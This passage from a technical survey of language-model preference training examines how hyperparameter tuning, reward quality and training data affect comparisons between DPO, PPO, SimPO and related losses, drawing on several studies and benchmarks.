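where φ is the height of the bell curve. Method A appears to be almost 1.8 points better. It will also win nearly every time. There are 17 results in all, each equally likely to be the highest, and 16 of them belong to A, so A wins 94% of such comparisons.

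| Configurations tried | Average of the best result, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 48 | 2.23 |

The advantage from extra tries grows slowly once both methods have had several. A method with 48 tries would beat one with 12 80% of the time, but by only 0.6 points on average. The scatter would need a standard deviation of more than 8 points for this difference in tries to produce SimPO's average lead of 5 points. Neighboring settings also tend to give similar results, so 48 real configurations count for fewer than 48 independent tries.

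Whether the 1.77-point gain lasts depends on where the scatter came from. It may have been pure chance, such as a lucky order of training examples or a set of test prompts that happened to suit one model. In that case, if the team retrains the winning configuration with a new seed and tests it on new prompts, its expected score falls back to the mean and the gain disappears. Retesting the same trained model removes only the luck in the test, because a model that came out well by chance in training will still be good.

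The other possibility is that some settings really are better. The gain then persists in every retest, and anyone who copies the settings gets it too. But the gain is not evidence about the loss function, because 16 tries with method B would have produced an equally good configuration. Researchers can detect this only by searching equally for both methods.

In practice, scatter usually comes from both chance and the settings. If each accounts for half of the variance, about 0.9 of the 1.77 points will remain on a retest, and an equal search of settings for method B would remove that remainder too. Researchers who choose a configuration by its AlpacaEval score and then report the same score include the gains from both chance and tuning.

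### How much DPO depends on its settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues measured the scatter for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026), using five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model went through the same SFT, then one pass of DPO over about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci dataset.

The researchers trained all five Qwen3 sizes on the same nine settings, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added settings where the results looked promising, for a total of 70 across the five sizes. They also trained three Llama models on the nine shared settings, and repeated the Qwen3 grid with UltraFeedback in place of Dolci. Training and testing took 11,849 hours on H100 graphics processors.

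They scored every model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat tests (Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating), in which an LLM judge compares answers. The other seven are static tests, which a program can score without a judge. They cover skills such as answering science questions, doing school mathematics and following formatting instructions. A Qwen model and a Google Gemma model judged the chat answers separately.

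Elo ratings come from chess and are the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A model with a lead of d points has a chance of winning of

1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

At 4 billion parameters, the best of 16 DPO settings scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which gives it an 84.5% chance of beating the worst. The gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, or about a 73% chance of winning. So the choice of settings mattered more than whether DPO was used, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model it started from.

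Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so some of the 295-point gap between the best and worst must be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If all 16 configurations were equally good, the best and worst would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so an average gap of 295 points would require a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points. The nine shared settings also ranked fairly similarly at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.82 on the chat tests (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). Chance differences between separate training runs would not normally produce such similar rankings.

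#### What to tune on

Validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training, is the easiest tuning signal to obtain, but it was a poor guide. Mahadik and colleagues score each choice of configuration by its regret, which is 0 for the best configuration available and 1 for the worst. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the static ones. For the smallest model, that configuration was the worst on the chat tests.

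Part of the reason is that beta itself changes the loss. But even among configurations with the same beta, the rank correlation between low loss and the average benchmark score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. In an earlier set of runs with a different SFT recipe, choosing the configuration with the lowest loss worked better for the static tests, with a regret of 0.16, but the regret on the chat tests was still 0.39.

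Different benchmarks favor different settings. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the static tests was ten times the best one for chat. The chat tests mostly agreed with one another, with average rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 at the five model sizes, while the static tests hardly agreed at all (−0.10 to 0.27). The static tests disagree partly because they measure different abilities, as Mahadik and colleagues point out, and the disagreement doesn't make any of them a bad test. But a researcher who tunes two methods on chat and then compares their mathematics scores is comparing them at settings that were not tuned for mathematics.

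Changing the judge made little difference for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, where the two judges' overall chat rankings had correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. Tuning on very small models to save compute is therefore risky.

#### Whether settings carry over

Many researchers borrow settings from an earlier paper or tune on a small model and reuse the result on a larger one. In this study, reusing settings sometimes worked perfectly and sometimes failed completely. Judged by the average of all eleven benchmarks, the best shared setting for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was also the best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but its regret on the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.997. Settings did not transfer reliably between model families of similar size either. The rankings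 for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of −0.40.

Changing the preference data had an even clearer effect on the larger models. The table shows which of the nine shared settings had the best average across all benchmarks, again for each dataset, and the regret from using that setting on the other dataset. Learning rates are in millionths.

| Model size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, beta) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, beta) | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
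|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best setting for one dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. Training length may explain some of this. A pass over UltraFeedback took about 469 steps and a pass over Dolci about 2,031, so the UltraFeedback runs may have needed larger updates at each step to make the same progress.

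Better settings may lie outside the grid, since every winning setting on Dolci has the lowest beta tested and every winning setting on UltraFeedback has the highest learning rate. The study also covers only one pair of datasets, which isn't enough to tell how common such reversals are.

Mahadik and colleagues' results with Qwen3 give a reason to recheck the DPO baseline in the SimPO experiments. Meng and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, and the highest learning rate they tried was one millionth, the lowest in Mahadik and colleagues' grid. If Mistral and Llama 3 respond to UltraFeedback as Qwen3 did, the published DPO scores are too low. But settings carry over badly between model families, and Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for SimPO, so a wider search might raise its scores as well.

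#### Cheaper tuning

Partial runs of the target model were a better guide than settings borrowed from another model. After 600 steps, about 30% of a run on Dolci, the ranking of the configurations had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration that led after 600 steps also finished first.

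No single stopping point is safe in every case. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat scores dropped to 0.08 about a fifth of the way through training and was back at 0.72 by 30%. Still, dropping the weakest configurations early frees compute that a team can use to search more settings for its baselines.

Mahadik and colleagues also used their results to simulate several automatic search methods. When each of two parallel workers had time for eight full runs, methods that learned from earlier tries found better settings than random search in most simulations. No method had an advantage when each worker had time for only one run.

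### Methods that need less tuning

Some inventors of new methods would reply that tuning is unequal because their methods are meant to need less of it. *SimPER* (2025) introduces a loss with no settings of its own and presents the reduced tuning as a main benefit. Liao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues make similar arguments. They would say that if a method gives good results on the first try, it matters little that DPO could catch up after a dozen.

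In Mahadik and colleagues' study, one DPO run on Dolci with the 8-billion-parameter model took about 105 processor-hours, so 12 runs would take about 1,260 and 48 runs about 5,050. A team that can pay for only one run needs to know how well each method does in one run, so for many users it doesn't matter how the methods compare after more tuning.

But this claim is about tuning effort, which a comparison of best scores doesn't measure. A method that scores higher on the first try can still score lower after both methods are tuned. Suppose a steady method averages 30 points across configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a sensitive method averages 28.5, with a standard deviation of 2. Assume also that all the variation comes from real differences between settings.

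| Configurations tried for each method | Steady method, best score | Sensitive method, best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| 16 | 30.4 | 32.0 |

Papers that use different tuning budgets could correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the steady method or the sensitive one is better. Reporting each method's scores across a range of tuning budgets would show both results.

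A fair comparison also counts the new method's own tuning. RMiPO took its beta and margins from SimPO's search range, and ξ-DPO recommends the percentiles that performed best among those it tested. Even a loss with no settings of its own needs a learning rate, which Liao and colleagues tuned for both RMiPO and SimPER. The learning rate is also one of the two settings behind the 295-point spread in DPO's Elo ratings.

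A fair test would fix every setting in advance, including the learning rate or a rule for choosing it. The researchers would then apply the method to models and datasets that its inventors had not used, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare the results with DPO at default settings that were also fixed in advance. If the new method did better, that would support the claim that it needs less tuning. To find out whether the loss itself is better, they would try 4 and then 16 configurations of each method, choose the best on one set of prompts, and score them on another. If DPO caught up, the new method's benefit would be that it needs less tuning.

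Half of that experiment is already available for Qwen3. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores and training costs of all their DPO configurations, so anyone can calculate how DPO's best score grows with the number of configurations tried. The inventors of a new method would have to repeat the SFT and testing, but they could spend their training budget on their own method.

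## Controlled comparisons of DPO and PPO

Comparing DPO with PPO is harder than comparing DPO with a variant such as SimPO, because PPO has many more components and a mistake in any of them can make PPO look weak. Four studies from 2023 and 2024 reached different conclusions, partly because some groups got PPO to work much better than others did.

### The original comparison

Rafailov and colleagues' cleanest test, in May 2023, used film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued reviews from their opening words, and an existing classifier scored how positive the results were. This score served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly what both methods try to maximize. They trained PPO with four targets for the KL divergence from the reference model and DPO with four values of beta, and recorded the reward and the divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO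 at every level of divergence.

DPO found a model with higher reward than PPO's at the same KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model. This is evidence that something was wrong with the PPO runs. The model that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty must have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. Since DPO got more reward with the same network, PPO had not reached its maximum. A flawed reward model can't be the reason, so either PPO had poor settings or it is hard to optimize even with good ones.

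In summarization, DPO led by four points when both methods used their best sampling temperatures. PPO was much more sensitive to temperature than DPO, and at high temperatures its summaries could be as poor as those of the untrained model. The researchers also had the two models, which were trained on Reddit posts, summarize news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

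### A simpler form of reinforcement learning

In February 2024, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models. Much of its machinery is meant to keep updates small and stable, which matters for a network that starts from random parameters. But a language model after SFT already writes well and puts most of its probability on a few tokens. When the researchers trained models with PPO, its clipping step affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm.

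They returned to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole answer as a single action. The model samples an answer, and REINFORCE subtracts the running average of earlier rewards from that answer's reward. If the difference is positive, the update makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A second version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. If Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, with the KL penalty already subtracted, and R̄ is the average of all k rewards, the weight on the answer is

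Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1) = k/(k − 1) · (Rᵢ − R̄)

RLOO is therefore close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Like GRPO, it needs no value model.

GPT-4 compared each model's output with human-written summaries or the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset. The table gives win rates for two families of open models, Pythia and Llama.

| Method | Summarization, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
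|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in all three columns, but it beat DPO only in summarization. RLOO beat both PPO and DPO in all three, though with two answers per prompt its lead over DPO in the last column was only 0.3 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

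PPO's dialogue scores look too low to represent the algorithm fairly. On the Llama model, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 104 for DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested PPO without clipping and with λ set to 1. λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's estimates, and at 1 PPO uses the full reward of the finished answer. This version scored 52.3%, compared with 32.0% for standard PPO. Clipping had hardly mattered, so most of the 20-point gap probably came from λ or from a fault in the run. The experiment is good evidence for RLOO but weak evidence that DPO beats PPO.

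### Repairing PPO

In April 2024, Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach by keeping PPO and looking for what makes it work well. They also set λ to 1.

Their most revealing experiments used APPS, a collection of programming problems with three levels of difficulty. Test cases show whether a program is correct, so PPO needed no reward model. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The evaluation metric was pass@5, the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves. The researchers started from Code Llama with 34 billion parameters and added three changes to PPO one after another.

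| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

An advantage is how much better or worse an answer scored than the value model predicted. Normalization subtracts the average advantage in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. The size of an update then doesn't depend on whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, and it matters less if the value model's estimates are all too high or too low.

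Large batches help when correct answers are rare. The baseline used batches of 64 programs, and the improved version used 512 by default. If 2% of programs pass, more than a quarter of the smaller batches contain no correct program, while the larger ones contain about ten on average.

After an update, the moving reference model's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and those of the model in training (an exponential moving average), so the reference model trails behind. The KL penalty then limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it ends up from the SFT model. This may be useful when the SFT model is poor, but it changes the objective that PPO and DPO are supposed to share. Some of PPO's final lead over DPO may come from the looser constraint.

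Xu and colleagues say large batches helped most. But in their introductory results, normalization accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points gained. They added the changes in only one order, so it is unclear how much large batches would have helped without normalization.

Baseline PPO may have improved single answers even though it scored below the SFT model on pass@5, which gives a model five tries, because reinforcement learning can make single answers better while making them less varied. A similar pattern appeared on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, where baseline PPO raised the share of problems solved within ten tries from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered the share solved within 1,000 tries from 12.0% to 7.7%.

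#### DPO on code

For APPS, the researchers used an iterative form of DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and test cases determined which were correct. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the preferred answer. After this training, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% on introductory problems, below both SFT and the improved PPO. With 7 billion parameters, neither method beat the SFT model, which scored 30.0%, compared with 29.4% for PPO and 20.9% for iterative DPO.

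On CodeContests, the ordinary DPO model trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Each model then wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model often wrote meaningless code fragments.

A score of zero suggests that training had broken the model. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for DPO and varied the batch size, but they don't report trying a lower learning rate. Beta was probably not the cause, since changing it from 0.05 to 0.2 moved DPO's average on APPS by less than a point. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness partly to a mismatch between the training pairs and what the model itself would write. In one test of this idea, they trained a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama without SFT. Skipping SFT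 lowered DPO's average on APPS from 12.8% to 0.24%, and PPO's from 15.1% to 13.8%.

#### Safety and dialogue

The starting model also mattered in the researchers' safety experiments, which used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the SafeRLHF dataset. For each pair of answers, the researchers preferred the more helpful one if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Separate models scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's creators.

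| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a general dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
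| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The better-matched starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1, but PPO had almost no room to improve. No version of DPO did as well as PPO on both measures.

The paper's main comparison uses the data that suited each method best. DPO, trained on the filtered pairs, had a safety rate of 95.8%, and PPO, trained on all the pairs, had a rate of 99.5%. Xu and colleagues also trained PPO on the filtered pairs. Its safety rate was then 94.9% and its helpfulness −8.04, both worse than DPO's, though DPO apparently had the better-matched starting model.

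The repairs to PPO made almost no difference on a general dialogue dataset. A reward model not used in training scored baseline PPO at 0.706, the improved version at 0.718 and DPO at 0.611. Even baseline PPO beat DPO on this dataset, so bad PPO code does not fully explain DPO's earlier wins. GPT-4 chose PPO's answer for 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's for 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO by 45% to 29%.

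### Five datasets and one starting model

Two months later, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using learned reward models and a much wider range of tests. Each run started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after SFT. DPO learned directly from preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and sampled answers to their prompts. The researchers ran this comparison on five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. They scored the models on eleven benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores.

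| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Training on Chatbot Arena with either method left the model below the SFT model's score of 56.8.

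Some categories differed by more than the average, in both directions. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning. It was 0.1 points ahead in following instructions, 0.1 behind in factual knowledge and 2.5 behind in truthfulness. Its coding lead was the most consistent, appearing on all five datasets. The safety lead comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO did 12.1 points better; on the other four datasets, it was slightly behind on average. DPO was more truthful on four of the five datasets, by as much as 8.0 points on Nectar.

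The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO scored 6.3 points higher with UltraFeedback than with Chatbot Arena, a difference nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. When the researchers chose UltraFeedback's preferred answers by averaging ratings on separate qualities, instead of using a single overall rating, DPO's score rose from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain about as large as PPO's average lead.

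Random variation may be nearly as large as PPO's lead. In a later experiment on batch sizes, Ivison and colleagues report 61.7 for the same PPO setup that scored 62.2 on UltraFeedback in the main results. Using the lower score, PPO's average lead would be just under 0.6 points.

### What the researchers held equal

None of the studies tuned DPO and PPO equally. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but mention no search for DPO. Xu and colleagues improved PPO one component at a time on the same tasks they then used to compare it with DPO. On the coding data, they also trained PPO for 16 passes and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, but trained DPO for only one pass because its scores were already falling.

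Ivison and colleagues took their DPO settings from earlier work, after pilot runs suggested that those settings suited a range of datasets. For PPO, they measured how beta affected the average on their own benchmarks. But their PPO setup was also open to criticism because, although they normalized advantages, they used batches of 64, the size that had worked badly for Xu and colleagues on code. When they tried updates based on four times as many answers, the average fell from 61.7 to 61.4, so the best batch size may depend on the task.

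Reward quality differed even more between the studies. On programming problems, the test cases gave PPO a nearly perfect reward, which is rarely available for open-ended requests. PPO's large leads on code are therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a learned reward model. Ivison and colleagues tested whether better reward models would help in their setting. They had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. The average score was 61.1 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and 56.9 with a 13-billion-parameter one. But using the larger one in PPO raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better mathematics scores.

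Another 13-billion-parameter reward model was trained on about four times as many preference pairs. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test for reward models, compared with 61.0 for the earlier one. But the PPO model trained with it scored 61.6, slightly lower than the PPO model trained with the earlier reward model. Researchers can readily blame PPO's losses on a weak reward model, but it is hard to confirm that explanation from the reward model's own test scores.

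PPO also had the advantage of learning from new answers sampled during training. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find the best use of a fixed set of human judgments, but not if the aim is to compare the two update rules. Sampling was also slow. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, a PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days and a DPO run nine hours. PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has compared any answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%.

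### The experimenters' regress

After the APPS results, a supporter of PPO could blame almost any loss on a bad implementation. This is often reasonable, because one missing component can lower PPO's score by 20 points. But if a win is the only evidence that PPO was implemented well, no experiment could count against PPO.

The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of circle the experimenters' regress. He had studied the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's 1969 report that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whether those detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) traces the argument to Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985). Collins concluded that scientists escape the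 circle only through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes his view that calibration validates results independently of how physicists interpret them. Physicists can feed a detector a known signal, such as an electrostatic pulse, and see whether it responds.

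Researchers can check PPO in a similar way, without asking whether it beats DPO at the disputed task. The film-review experiment allowed such a check because the true reward was known, and PPO earned less of it than was possible. Ivison and colleagues made another check when larger batches destabilized their training. They found that the value model was learning too slowly to give reliable estimates, and they fixed the problem by computing those estimates more often, with the latest version of the models. Their reasons for this repair did not depend on how PPO compared with DPO.

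Collins answered Franklin by arguing that calibration also depends on assumptions. According to Cardiff University's page on Collins's fieldwork, Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the electrostatic calibration. He could have denied that an electrostatic pulse affects a detector as a gravitational wave would. Checks on PPO implementations have a similar problem. Advantage normalization raised scores by 20 points on introductory APPS problems and by 0.01 on the dialogue scale, so a PPO implementation without it could pass a check on dialogue and still perform badly on code. The checks are most convincing when they use the same model and the same kind of reward as the disputed comparison.

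DPO's supporters can make the same excuses. They could say that a bad learning rate caused DPO's score of zero on CodeContests, and nobody can rule that out without retraining the model at other rates.

### Evidence since 2024

Ivison and colleagues used one DPO setting for all five datasets in their comparison, but Mahadik and colleagues later found that the best setting can change sharply with the data. Searching for the best setting on each dataset might therefore raise DPO's average by more than 0.7 points. It might also raise PPO's average, since Ivison and colleagues used the same PPO learning rate and beta throughout.

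Researchers have also moved away from PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites newer algorithms, including DAPO and GSPO, which are both from 2025 and related to GRPO. For these methods, whether sampling new answers is worth the extra computation matters more than whether PPO's update rule beats DPO's.

The summarization experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) suggest that sampling explains much of reinforcement learning's advantage, since DPO improved by more than six points when it learned from newly sampled summaries. Xu and colleagues' earlier dialogue results also suggest this. Iterative DPO, which also learns from the model's own answers, scored 0.678, closing about three-fifths of the gap between DPO's 0.611 and PPO's 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers on 36 prompts and iterative DPO's on 28, with 36 ties, a difference that could easily be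 due to chance.

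## Benchmarks of many methods under one protocol

DPO and PPO are two of dozens of methods. If researchers compared every pair in a separate paper, the models, data and software would differ from paper to paper. A benchmark avoids this by running many methods under one protocol, with the same starting models, training data, code and tests.

Three recent benchmarks cover most of the common methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight offline losses. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 algorithms, about half of them from classical reinforcement learning. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested eight methods at up to four model sizes and compared DPO with 19 alternatives at one size.

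| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 7B |
| Training tasks | Chat, summarization, mathematics | Summarization, helpful and harmless dialogue | School mathematics |
| Tuning of each method | At least six betas, usually with four learning rates | Three settings with about three values each | None, with one learning rate for all |
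| Computation | 651 GPU-days | Over 3,500 runs, 30,000 TPU-hours | About 240 runs, 235 GPU-hours |

The benchmarks reach different conclusions. Gorbatovski and colleagues find that one feature of the loss matters a lot for some models. Spangher and colleagues rank simple reinforcement-learning methods and DPO near the top, with PPO well below them. Li concludes that the choice of loss hardly matters and that the best method changes with model size.

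### ORPO and ASFT with a separate SFT stage

Like ORPO, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) normally adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. The other six losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested are applied after SFT. To test whether using a single stage hurt performance, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

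| Procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, starting from the plain model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT, then the combined loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% starting from the same SFT model. A benchmark that ran ORPO only in its published form would have placed it almost nine points below DPO. ORPO caught up only when the researchers both added an SFT stage and dropped the SFT term from its loss.

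The algebra suggests why the combined loss is a poor choice. If p(y) is an answer's probability after correction for length, ASFT's preference term works out to

−log p(a) − log( 1 − p(b) )

where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one. The first part is already the SFT loss on the preferred answer, so adding the SFT loss again only gives imitation more weight. ORPO's preference term contains the same part.

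ORPO and ASFT had no beta parameter, so the researchers added one and tuned it. This raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score by another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On a summarization task with a 3B model, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Once all eight methods had the same two-stage form, Gorbatovski and colleagues sorted them by how each loss uses a pair of answers. Pairwise losses, used by DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses have one term that raises the preferred answer's score and another that lowers the rejected answer's score. The pointwise methods are ASFT, APO-Zero (anchored preference optimization), NCA (noise contrastive alignment) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO).

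The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with SFT on the UltraChat dataset and preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Type | Best beta | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of three best settings | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 0.003 | 26.8% | 26.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 0.001 | 28.2% | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 1.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 21.5% |
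| ORPO | Pairwise | 0.5 | 28.3% | 25.7% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 0.003 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.2% | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 0.1 | 20.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both tests. The order among the pairwise methods is much less certain. ORPO has the highest score at its best setting but the lowest mean over its three best settings, so its first place may be partly due to a lucky run.

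The researchers used a permutation test on the split into pairwise and pointwise methods. They calculated the difference between the groups' average scores for each of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the pairwise-pointwise split gave the largest difference on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and both versions of the AlpacaEval 2 score, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014, the smallest value this test can give.

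At 3B, the results were mixed. The same split scored highest on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction. With the correction, the difference shrank to half a point (p = 0.057), and there was almost no difference on MT-Bench (p = 0.443).

Any eight scores can be split into a top four and a bottom four, so a p-value of 1/70 means little if researchers choose the split after seeing the scores. The replications are better evidence. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On Qwen 2.5 14B, every pairwise method also had a higher average score across six mathematics tests, which don't need an LLM judge, but on Qwen 2.5 7B the two groups overlapped.

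The methods also differ in other ways, but two further experiments isolate the effect of using a pairwise rather than a pointwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scoring formula of AlphaPO, another DPO variant, and used it in both kinds of loss. On Qwen 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on the mathematics tests and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a scoring formula from a third family, the averages were 28.4% for pairwise and 27.5% for pointwise. At 7B, the pairwise versions also scored higher, but only by about 0.2 and 0.3 points.

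Unequal tuning can't explain the result, because the methods that did worse were tuned more. If the researchers ran the full grids they describe for Llama 8B, they tried 24 to 36 settings for each pointwise method and 18 each for DPO and IPO. They tried only seven for SimPO, all at one learning rate.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to what they call prompt bias, where a model scores all the answers to some prompts higher than all the answers to others. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so it stays the same when both scores rise or fall by the same amount, while a pointwise loss changes. The table shows this for two sets of invented scores, with −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) as the pairwise loss and −log σ(r(a)) − log σ(−r(b)) as the pointwise loss.

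| Score of the preferred answer | Score of the rejected answer | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The model ranks the two answers equally well in both rows, but training can cut the pointwise loss by more than half by lowering both scores by two. A model with limited capacity may use some of it to make such shifts instead of correcting pairs it still ranks wrongly.

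This account predicts a gap only at intermediate difficulty. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity for both jobs. If it is very hard, the model can't remove the bias with either kind of loss. The researchers tested this on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, using artificial data with inflated scores for half the prompts. Over 1,000 runs of each configuration, the two kinds of loss gave similar accuracy with one hidden unit, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three, and the gap closed with more than four. Without the inflated scores, there was no gap at any size.

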